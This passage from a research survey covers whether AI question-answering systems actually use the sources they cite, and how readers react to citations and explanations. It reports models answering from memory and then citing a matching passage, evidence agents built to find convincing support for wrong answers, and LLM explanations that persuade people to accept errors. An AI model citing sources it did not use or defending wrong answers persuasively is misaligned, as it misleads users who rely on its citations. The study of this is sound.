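A two-stage system can avoid these uncertainties. The first stage selects the evidence, and the second answers from that evidence alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as faithful by construction, since the second stage has no other text to use. That reasoning is weaker for a large language model, which can still answer from what it learned in training when given only a single sentence.

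### Changing a fact in the passages

Replacing the answer in the passages with a false one can show whether a model is reading them or relying on memory. A model that reads the passages will repeat the false answer, while one that relies on memory will give the original. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with numbers, mostly dates, using 800 questions for each of six small open models. If a number appeared in both the passages and the model's answer, they changed it everywhere in the passages and asked again.

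After the change, the passages for one question put the start or end of the Seljuk Empire in 1866. The model answered that the empire began in 1037, the original date, and cited two of the passages. For a question about when Apple made the first iPhone, the altered passages gave 1967. The model repeated that date, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd.

The models gave the original number in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the test could decide. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The two smallest models often left out citations. The rest cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers, so the presence of a citation did not indicate where an answer came from.

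The rates depend on details of the test. An earlier version of the test left the original number in the titles of some passages, where a model could read it, and this raised the rate for one Qwen model from 8.2% to 18.7%. The rate for the same model was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. Some of what the test counts as reliance on memory is sensible resistance to an implausible date. For instance, when the passages put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029, the largest Qwen model often gave the false date and added that it might be an error.

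A model may also follow a passage when it could have answered from memory. One Qwen model could produce the number without any passages in 220 cases, but it still followed the altered text in 191 of them. It relied on memory in 13.2% of those 220 cases, compared with 2.9% of the cases where it could not produce the number without passages. This limits removal tests too, because a model that can answer without the passage may still have used the passage when it was present.

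Abbas and colleagues also found that several programs for checking support could not identify which answers came from memory. They argue that no such program could, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is right for ordinary text, as the Berlin example shows. In their test, however, the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a good program should have rejected those answers. The results were poor also because the programs failed to detect a changed number.

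### Finding the facts without connecting them

A system that copies its answer from the text may still not have followed the reasoning that its evidence sentences suggest. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, studied this problem on HotpotQA, whose questions mostly require facts from two paragraphs.

One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One sentence in the text dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A careful reader would use the date in the first sentence to find the second. But if only one sentence mentions a country gaining independence at a particular time, a system can answer "India" without using the Cold War's start date. It can separately find the only sentence about the Cold War and highlight both, so the reader sees a complete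 argument even though the system did not use the date to connect the two sentences.

Trivedi and colleagues call this *disconnected reasoning*, or DiRe. Their test for it has three steps:

1. Remove one of the two supporting paragraphs and record the system's answer, its confidence and the evidence it selects.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the other one and record the same things.
3. Take the more confident of the two answers, and combine the two sets of evidence.

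The system never processes both facts together, so it can't connect them. If the combined result is still correct, the system didn't need to connect them.

The language model XLNet had an F1 score of 71.9 for its answers on the normal test. Trivedi and colleagues estimate that it could have earned all but 17.5 of those points by disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting facts. A much simpler model also earned about 17.5 points by connecting facts, so most of XLNet's advantage over it came from being better at answering without connecting them.

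A system can also choose the right supporting sentences without connecting information across paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues (2020) trained XLNet on texts that each lacked one of the two paragraphs needed to answer the question, and its combined selections scored 75.7 for finding the supporting sentences. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) reported similar results for four systems. Its training method cut BERT's supporting-sentence score with the paragraphs kept apart from 64.1 to 54.6, while the normal score fell only from 83.8 to 82.8. The method made much less difference to XLNet.

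The test shows that a system *could* have succeeded without connecting the facts, but the system may behave differently with the full text. The test can also wrongly count against a system that already has one of the facts and correctly connects it to the other. The models are old, but it is still true that a set of sentences that would convince a reader can come from a process that never combined them.

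### Does use matter to the reader?

Wallat and colleagues argue that it does, above all in fields such as law and medicine. With some of the steps filled in, the argument is:

1. The documents in these fields are often so complex that a reader can't fully judge whether a passage supports the answer.
2. Such a reader has to rely on the system to have worked from the documents properly.
3. A citation encourages this reliance, because people take it to show where the answer came from.
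4. If the system answered from memory and found a matching passage afterwards, the answer is only as reliable as its memory.
5. The reader therefore needs to know whether the system used the passage, as well as whether the passage seems to support the answer.

Van Dort and Heuss add that people who depend on AI for information and lack the expertise to assess the documents themselves have the most to lose.

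One objection is that evidence is equally good however someone found it. If a historian remembers a date and then looks for a book to cite, the footnote is still good as long as the book gives that date. Likewise, a reader who opens the document about Germany's capital learns that it is Berlin, whether or not the model needed the document. Checking for support will expose a post-rationalised citation that is wrong, like the one to the nightlife document, and a correct one still gives the reader the evidence.

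Abbas and colleagues reject this, arguing that a passage can't confirm a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong. A source that matches a system's memory can be better confirmation than one the system merely copied, provided the memory doesn't come from the same source.

The objection is convincing for a single answer that the reader can check completely, but the first premise is about readers who can't do that. Even a reader who understands the cited passage may not see the evidence that the system left out. Suppose four retrieved documents date a treaty to 1936 and a fifth dates it to 1937, which is also the date the model would give without any documents. If the model selects a source that matches this date, it will cite the fifth document. The quotation supports the answer but doesn't show that the other four documents disagree.

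Whether the system used the cited sentence also helps predict its later answers. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on ten questions about its drug guidelines. One reads the guidelines and the other answers from memory, but both get all ten right with supporting citations. The hospital then lowers a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg. The system that reads the guidelines will probably give the new dose, but the other may still answer 10 mg and cite the new guideline. A doctor who relies on the ten good results without opening the guideline will miss the error.

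Those results were good evidence about the ten answers but not about how the second system works. Familiar questions are especially poor tests of this because a model can answer them from memory. Questions about new, obscure or deliberately altered facts are a better way to find out whether a system uses its sources.

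## Whether readers notice that a sentence does not support the answer

An evidence sentence gives readers something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) measured this effect with the evidence agents mentioned earlier, which look for the most convincing sentence for any answer they are given.

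### Sentences chosen to convince

Each agent works with a question-answering model called the judge. The judge reads a question, a list of possible answers and one or more sentences from a passage, and estimates the probability of each answer. The agent tries every sentence in the passage and picks the one that gives its assigned answer the highest probability:

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s\in S}\;p(a\mid s,Q,A)$$

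Here $S$ is the set of sentences in the passage, $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the list of possible answers and $a$ is the answer the agent has to support. To pick a second sentence, the agent keeps the first and repeats the search. Some agents skip the search because they have learned to predict how each sentence would affect the judge. The rule doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so an agent looks for support for a wrong answer the same way as for a right one.

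Perez and colleagues tested whether such sentences also convince people, using 100 questions from RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students, with four answers to each question. People recruited online saw a question, its answers and a single sentence, but not the passage it came from. With no sentence, they chose an assigned wrong answer 15.8% of the time. With a sentence that the best agent had picked for that answer, they chose it 31.1% of the time. For right answers, the agent's sentence raised the figure from 52.5% to 74.6%. Sentences that human annotators had picked for the same purpose were about as convincing, with 30.4% for wrong answers and 75.1% for right ones.

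In one example, the question is what causes many big fires, and the four options are a cigarette, dry grass, fires starting by themselves and people's carelessness. The passage says that carelessness is the cause. It also says that a lighted cigarette, or a broken bottle lying on dry grass, can start a fire, and that a fire can start on its own. For each option, an agent found a sentence that led people to choose it. A sentence about what *can* start a fire doesn't show what causes many big ones, but people who saw only that sentence had no better evidence.

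People who read all four agents' sentences together chose "carelessness". They could compare the sentences, which a reader shown a single highlighted sentence cannot do. Across the 100 questions, people who read the agents' sentences answered 73.2% correctly after reading an average of 3.3 sentences. With the full passages, which averaged 18.2 sentences, they answered 82.3% correctly.

Agents that only matched words were worse at supporting wrong answers. On DREAM, a similar set of questions about dialogues, people chose the assigned wrong answer 28.4% of the time when shown no sentence, 24.5% when shown a sentence picked by one of these agents, and 38.7% when the agent used the language model BERT as its judge. So a program that handles language better can also be better at finding misleading evidence.

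The effect depends on the question. In early experiments on SQuAD, the agents could convince the judge only of the correct answer. Some questions in datasets like SQuAD have only one candidate answer, such as a "when" question about a passage with a single date. The teachers who wrote the RACE exams made the wrong options plausible on purpose, so RACE probably exaggerates how easily ordinary text can support a wrong answer. The agents were also looking for persuasive sentences, which most systems don't do. However, a system that chooses an answer and then searches for a sentence to support it does much the same thing whenever that answer is wrong.

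### Highlighting a sentence in its passage

Readers can usually read more than one sentence of the source. Lamm and colleagues studied 354 untrained raters, all native English speakers living in the United States, who could read the whole passage. Each rater judged about 41 answers from a pool of 100, half of which were wrong. A question-answering model had produced the wrong answers, and the instructions warned raters that the system was wrong about half the time.

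Even so, the raters marked about 71% of the answers as correct. They accepted more than 90% of the right answers but also at least half of the wrong ones, so they did no better than chance on wrong answers. Lamm and colleagues call this a confirmation bias, a tendency to look for reasons to agree.

One group saw only the answer span highlighted. A second group also saw the sentence containing it highlighted, and a third saw additional marks linking phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing. The second group rejected 47.1% of the wrong answers and the third 49.7%. Half of the answers were right, and the first group correctly judged 67.5% of all answers and 90.4% of the right ones, so it must have rejected about 44.6% of the wrong ones (2 × 67.5 − 90.4 = 44.6).

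Highlighting the sentence helped raters catch two or three more wrong answers in every hundred, a small gain that may be due to chance (p = 0.08). The extra marks had a clearer effect (p = 0.015), but the researchers added them by hand, and a real system would sometimes link the wrong phrases.

A likely reason for the weak effect is that all three groups could already read the sentence, and the highlight showed raters where to look but not what to compare. Raters who saw the highlighted sentence did about equally badly on both main kinds of error. They caught 48.0% of the answers where the passage was about a different person or thing from the question, and 46.1% of those where it was about the right one but gave different information.

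### Sentences and paragraphs, on screen and in speech

Evidence helps more when it gives readers text they would not otherwise have. González and colleagues had 525 people judge answers from a system built on DPR, the retriever and reader model described earlier. Each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, while rejecting an answer had no effect on pay. Accepting every answer would have earned no bonus on average, so participants had a reason to look carefully.

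The participants formed seven groups of 75. Five groups heard the answers from a voice assistant and two read them on a screen. All but one group also received the system's confidence in its answer, such as "41 percent". These percentages had been adjusted to be closer to how often the answers were right. The groups that received evidence also learned the title of the Wikipedia article it came from.

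| Format | What came with the answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nothing | 57.2% |
| Speech | Confidence | 68.1% |
| Speech | Confidence and a paragraph | 70.4% |
| Speech | Confidence and a one-sentence summary written by a person | 71.3% |
| Speech | Confidence and the evidence sentence | 75.6% |
| Screen | Confidence and the evidence sentence | 74.7% |
| Screen | Confidence and a paragraph | 77.6% |

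Listeners accepted 34% of the wrong answers when given the evidence sentence, compared with 40% when given confidence alone. On screen, people accepted 32% of the wrong answers with a sentence and 30% with a paragraph, the lowest share in any condition.

The same paragraph worked much better on screen than in speech. Hearing it took 30 to 40 seconds, and listeners, unlike readers, can't skip ahead or go back to a phrase. Nearly 65% of listeners found it too long, while over 85% of readers thought the length was right. In speech, the summary was not significantly better than confidence alone, even though it took no longer to hear than the evidence sentence and contained more information, so length was not the only problem.

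The advantage of a paragraph over a sentence on screen is less certain. González and colleagues report an improvement of about three percentage points, but the significance level they print, p < 0.4, would not normally count as evidence of one. Readers took about 16 seconds per question with a paragraph and 10 with a sentence. No group read answers on screen without evidence, so the study can't show exactly how much the evidence helped there.

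### Why wrong answers look right

González and colleagues also examined which answers misled people. The groups shown evidence mostly made mistakes on the same questions, which suggests that something about those questions and their evidence caused the errors. An annotator sorted the errors into three main types.

Plausibility accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors. For example, when asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is, the system answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" and gave a sentence describing him as a Portuguese Catholic priest and friar. The answer seems reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the right one, because Anthony is a saint and the sentence is about him. But the sentence doesn't mention adoption, parents or patron saints. Many people accepted the answer even though the system reported only 37% confidence.

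Another 30% to 35% of the errors came from **word overlap**. The earlier example of baseball's National League, where the system answered 30 teams, is of this type. The evidence sentence begins "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", which almost repeats the question, so anyone who stops reading there will accept the answer.

These two types of error need different checks. To catch the error about Saint Anthony, a reader has to look for each part of the question in the sentence and notice that "adoptive parents" is missing. That check doesn't catch the error about the National League, because every part of the question is in the sentence. The reader has to finish the sentence and work out what the number is a count of.

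Prior belief explained only 3% to 5% of the errors. Asked where in the body the longest bone is found, the system answered "femur". Many people know that the femur is the longest bone, and may have accepted the answer without noticing that the question was about location. The evidence sentence also calls the femur the thigh bone, so some may have considered the answer close enough.

The earlier experiments with added sentences showed that copying systems rely on similar clues, so many of their wrong answers will have the features that a hurried reader looks for. This may be why the raters in Lamm and colleagues' study did so badly on wrong answers. Those answers were the model's own mistakes, which were much harder to spot than random wrong answers would have been.

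### Right answers with poor evidence

Both studies measured whether people could recognise wrong answers, not whether they could recognise unsupported ones. González and colleagues removed right answers with poor evidence, such as the one about Oscar Nuñez above, because these cases would have confused a test of whether good evidence helps people find errors. Lamm and colleagues likewise took their right answers from passages in which human annotators had marked the answer.

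The study excluded right answers with poor evidence, where prior knowledge is most likely to hide a lack of support. The figure of 3% to 5% for prior belief therefore applies only to wrong answers, and is weak evidence of how often people overlook missing support for something they believe.

Accepting a right answer with poor evidence does no immediate harm. But a reader who doesn't notice the poor evidence may conclude that the system's citations are reliable, and then trust them on a question where the answer is wrong. To measure whether readers notice, a study would have to ask them whether the sentence supports the answer, separately from whether the answer is true.

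González and colleagues also removed ambiguous questions and answers of the wrong type, such as a place in reply to a "when" question. People would have easily rejected most answers of the wrong type, so removing them made the remaining errors harder to spot than those in a typical sample. The participants could not look anything up, though real users can.

### Passages compared with explanations

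Newer systems can also supply an explanation in the model's own words. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared such explanations with source text in an experiment with 162 people. The participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about protecting endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model to write these so that they would seem plausible.

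One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model that had read the article. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes objected to the wrong ones anyway.

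| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The last two rows follow from the groups' average accuracy, how often they accepted answers and the 30% share of wrong answers. The differences in overall accuracy were small and not statistically significant, but the groups made different mistakes. People with an explanation accepted nearly every answer, so they rarely rejected right answers but missed many wrong ones. People with three paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected more right answers.

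Average accuracy can therefore make explanations look better than they are. If people kept accepting and rejecting answers at these rates, the explanation group would have the highest overall accuracy of the three whenever fewer than about one in six answers were wrong, but it would still accept about 60% of those wrong answers. The rate of accepting wrong answers matters more than average accuracy to someone checking a drug dose.

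Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in an older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and others saw an explanation ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs. The two groups were about equally accurate overall (73% and 74%), but those with explanations took 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. The comparison changed greatly when the researchers separated the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had got wrong.

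| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Accepting a system's wrong answer is called *over-reliance*. Many participants wrote that the explanation had convinced them, especially when it quoted the retrieved paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

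Giving people the paragraphs as well as an explanation didn't solve the problem. Their accuracy on these claims was 43%, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs, though with only 16 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The group with both took slightly longer per claim than the group with only the paragraphs, so they probably did read the source text.

ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, but that error rate is out of date because it then ran on GPT-3.5, which was much weaker than current models. How people respond to a wrong explanation has apparently changed less, since Irons and colleagues found similar over-reliance three years later with a newer model.

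### Why explanations persuade more than passages

Readers given a passage have to judge for themselves whether the answer follows from it. An explanation usually includes a conclusion, and its author has already picked the facts that support it. Irons and colleagues relate this difference to earlier research on automation, which found that machines that gather information tend to help people, while machines that also recommend a decision make people less likely to notice errors.

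A passage can also contradict the answer, because nobody wrote it to defend that answer. If a system answers that 30 teams play in the National League, the source sentence still gives the correct number, 15. An explanation of the same answer could omit that number or change it, as ChatGPT did with a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by wins. ChatGPT correctly placed Torre fifth when arguing against the claim, but placed him third when arguing for it and attributed this to Wikipedia.

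Showing both sides worked better with quotations than with written arguments, possibly because the evidence agents could only copy sentences from the passage. An agent supporting a wrong answer was limited to what the passage contained, while ChatGPT could invent support for either side. ChatGPT's paired arguments reduced over-reliance, but people given ten paragraphs to read did about as well when ChatGPT was wrong and somewhat better when it was right.

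Readers can sometimes spot a wrong explanation because it contradicts itself. In one case, a claim said that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT judged the claim false, but its explanation gave the same two places. About 41% of the correct judgements that people made despite a wrong explanation came from noticing contradictions of this kind. When an explanation is consistent but has one wrong fact, readers have no contradiction to notice.

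Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes how coherent and understandable an explanation seems from how well it helps people reach their goals. In the paper's experiments, coherent explanations made people faster, but also less accurate when the answer was wrong.

### Evidence next to the answer

Explanations may do less harm if readers can easily compare them with the source. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people evaluate an AI system that judged eight claims to be true or false. Two boxes next to each verdict opened to show the documents behind it. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw the reasons for the verdict, another saw the reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw no explanation.

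About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the text on the same page reduced the effort, and that people may also take fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions. The participants were also paid, and may have been more thorough than someone searching at home.

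People followed wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time and right ones 73.4%. They followed wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when given reasons for the verdict, 32.1% when given reasons for the certainty and 35.5% when given no explanation, but these differences were not significant. Unlike in the other two studies, explanations did not increase over-reliance. The explanations referred to specific parts of the documents, which were one click away, so readers could compare the explanations with the documents directly. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment did not measure the effect of that access.

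One of the claims, based on a quotation taken out of context, was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. According to the original text, a badly placed windmill may never produce that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

An explanation in the study repeated this kind of error. One document's heading denied that a professor had ever said that a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. The AI quoted only the words after the denial, treated them as support for the claim, and listed them as a reason to be *less* certain that the claim was false. The quotation is accurate and seems to support the claim, so a reader would have to open the document to see the word "didn't" just before it.

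Participants with access to the documents could still judge them by appearances. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, so some participants looked for other signs of quality, most often statistics, which can make a passage seem more authoritative without making it support the answer any better. One participant wrote of trusting evidence with numbers from "respectable sources", although nothing showed where the numbers came from.

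### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong answers because they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, not because they can't help trusting machines. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the AI's answer.

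In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people relied on wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where working out the route alone took more effort, explanations reduced this over-reliance. It also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when a correct answer earned more money.

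This helps explain why people opened documents on the same page more often than people in other studies opened links. It also suggests a problem with highlights, which make it easy to check whether a sentence mentions the right words but no easier to check the surrounding text. A reader who finds the right words in a few seconds may feel they have checked enough and stop.

The comparison with mazes is limited because anyone can confirm a route through a maze by following it to the exit, while a sentence may not contain what a reader needs to confirm an answer. In that case, studying the sentence alone more carefully won't help. In González and colleagues' study, people also had bonuses as a reason to be careful, but they still accepted about a third of the wrong answers.

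### When more context helps

How much text a reader needs depends on the kind of answer. In Irons and colleagues' study, the form of the evidence did not affect accuracy for simple answers, such as where a study was done. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

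One article was about leaving food out for predators to protect the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct summary of its main finding was that nest losses fell from 53% to 22% and that the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. The wrong version reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. To reject it with confidence, a reader has to find the real results or check that the invented ones appear nowhere in the article. Three paragraphs may be enough to find the real results but not to rule out the invented ones.

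People with three paragraphs accepted fewer of these longer answers than the other groups did. They may have rejected answers they couldn't confirm, which would explain why they turned down so many right ones. This is sensible when the evidence is weak, since the reader can still go to the article. A careful reader who sees only part of a source should often consider an answer unconfirmed, but a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" doesn't allow for that.

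A reader can notice that a passage does not support a claim and still accept the claim. In Si and colleagues' study, one false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. One participant wrote that the paragraphs mentioned only a couple of tours and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true. Participants were also less accurate overall when the ten paragraphs did not include all the evidence needed to settle a claim.

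Longer passages help most when the missing information is close to the highlighted sentence, as in the earlier examples of *Howl's Moving Castle* and the seizure advice. But if the passage contains no evidence, as with Saint Anthony and adoptive parents, a longer extract gives the reader more text to search and may add more words that seem to match.

In González and colleagues' study, 40% of the people who read paragraphs on screen and suggested improvements wanted the important parts highlighted. Highlighting a sentence within its paragraph would save them some searching while keeping the context in view. But Lamm and colleagues' raters had this display and still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

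## When a citation gives good reason for trust

A reader who believes an answer because of the sentence highlighted next to it is relying on an argument, usually without putting it into words:

1. The highlighted words are in the source.
2. The source is reliable on this matter.
3. In context, the words support the answer.
4. So the answer is probably right.

When a program copies the words directly from the source, the reader doesn't have to check that the quotation is exact. Its reliability depends on where the source comes from. A hospital that restricts a system to its own current guidelines has already chosen sources it trusts. A system that searches the open web depends on the search engine's ranking, which failed when Google displayed a snippet claiming that Barack Obama was planning a coup. The name of the website helps only readers who know something about the site.

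Most systems leave the judgement of support to the reader, even when they show the surrounding text.

The argument also holds only if there is no stronger evidence against the answer. In the earlier example of five documents that give a date for a treaty, a reader who sees only the fifth can confirm all three premises and still believe a date that the other four contradict.

Suppose, for illustration, that every quotation is exact, that 80% support their answers, and that the source is right in 95% of those cases. The argument then holds for 76% of answers (0.80 × 0.95). Some of the other 24% will also be right, but not for the reason the reader has in mind. If 95% of quotations supported their answers, the argument would hold for about 90% of answers. Quoting more accurately could not produce this gain, because every quotation is already exact.

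Readers who trust an answer because it has a citation, without reading the cited passage, are relying on a weak sign if nearly every answer has one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told several models to cite their sources, and Gemini 3 Flash included at least one web address in 98.3% of its responses. Suppose a model cites this often and 90% of its responses are right. Even if every response without a citation were wrong, only about 92% of those with one would be right (90 out of 98.3). The study also found that a model's citation rate does not predict its accuracy.

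### What the reader's judgement adds

Reading the evidence sentence tells a reader more, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let $r$ be the share of a system's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that readers accept, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{a\,r}{a\,r+b\,(1-r)}$$

In the study by González and colleagues, people who saw an evidence sentence on screen accepted 32% of the wrong answers, so $b=0.32$. They judged 74.7% of all answers correctly. Half the answers were right, so 74.7% is the average of $a$ and 68%, the share of wrong answers they rejected. This gives $a=2\times0.747-0.68=0.814$. The table applies these rates to systems of different accuracy.

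| Share of all answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right | Share of rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 21% |
| 90% | 96% | 71% |

Readers are equally good at judging answers in every row. Their acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 2.5 (0.814 ÷ 0.32), so the 96% in the last row is mostly due to the system's own accuracy.

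Out of 1,000 answers from the most accurate system, readers would accept 733 right answers and 32 wrong ones, and reject 167 right answers and 68 wrong ones. Rejecting 167 right answers to avoid 68 wrong ones is probably worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but not for quiz questions.

The calculation assumes that readers accept the same shares of right and wrong answers however accurate the system is. But readers who are used to right answers may check less carefully. If they accepted 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, about 93% of the answers they accepted from the most accurate system would be right, only slightly more than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer without checking.

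The evidence sentence doesn't explain the whole improvement either, because the participants were also given the system's confidence in each answer. By the same calculation, 66% of the answers accepted by listeners who heard only the answer and the confidence were right, compared with 71% for listeners who also heard the evidence sentence.

The rates are averages over very different questions. Most of the mistakes came from about 50 of the 120 questions, so the chance of accepting a wrong answer must have been well above 32% for some questions and well below it for others. A reader can't tell which kind of question they have asked. The calculation also covers only whether answers are true, not whether the evidence supports them.

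### Ratings of trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied how citations affect trust when people see no quoted text. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and had zero, one or five numbered citations. Hovering over a number showed a web address. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant addresses with random ones from other people's questions.

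Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

According to the paper's summary, even random citations increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In the analysis, citations added 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. That isn't much larger than the standard error of either estimate, which is about 0.09. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

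It's also unclear why random citations would have lowered trust by 0.27, because a citation number looks the same whatever address it links to. Participants hovered over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. To lower the overall average by 0.27, trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points, yet trust in the answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55. Each participant saw only one kind of citation, so some of the 0.27 may come from differences between the groups of people.

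People gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. This may be because doubtful readers are more likely to check, or because checking makes readers more doubtful, and the study can't separate the two. Ding and colleagues favour the first explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, a citation reassures people because they can check it, and this makes them less likely to do so.

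Finding a random citation also didn't noticeably reduce people's trust in the chatbot's next answers. A reader who discovers that a citation has nothing to do with the answer should become more cautious about the system's other citations.

### Votes between answers

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked their own questions, received answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

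To estimate the effect of citations separately from the strength of the models, they used a formula of this kind:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\,(x_A-x_B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the values of some feature of their answers, such as the number of citations. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning votes.

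A language model compared each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Either coefficient means that if two models are equally strong and their answers differ by one unit on the study's scale, the answer with more of those citations has about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

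In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something quite different on a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task.

| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
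| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (together with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Included above |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Researchers may be better at judging citations in their own field. They may know the paper, and they can learn more from a reference with an author and a year than from a link to an unfamiliar website. But the two sites also differed in other ways, so this may not fully explain the result.

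On the scientific site, both models received the same 30 extracts from papers, so a citation that didn't support its claim usually meant that the model had misused a paper. Such a model may well have written a worse answer in other ways, and a researcher could have voted against it without looking at the citation. On the general site, each model searched separately, so answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones, may have come from more thorough searches and contained more useful information.

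Miroyan and colleagues also found that the label "irrelevant" included claims that went slightly beyond what the source said. A voter would have had to open the page and read closely to notice these, so the similar coefficients don't show that people would prefer a citation they could see was irrelevant. Neither analysis accounts for whether voters opened the sources. A better test would show the same answer to experts and to other readers, giving half of each group a passage that supports the answer and the rest a passage that doesn't.

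Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the votes on scientific answers and accounted for more features, including how evenly an answer's citations were spread over different sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. Zhao and colleagues had found a slightly positive effect for the number of citations in data from the same site. The sign of this effect therefore seems to depend on which other features the analysis includes, which is a reason for caution about all of these coefficients.

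Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of 169 comparisons by researchers. Answers whose citation numbers didn't match their reference lists were also 10.1 points less likely to win. People can see this fault without reading any source, so the finding doesn't show that they would notice when a cited passage doesn't support an answer.

Developers use such votes to train models, so if voters reward irrelevant citations, training may produce more of them. Developers also use language models as judges in place of people. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges by altering the reference lists of some answers. The judges could not open the sources. Wrong years or scrambled titles made them 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to a different paper, reduced their preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, although a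 reader who followed the links would have found this much more misleading than a wrong year.

### How often people open sources

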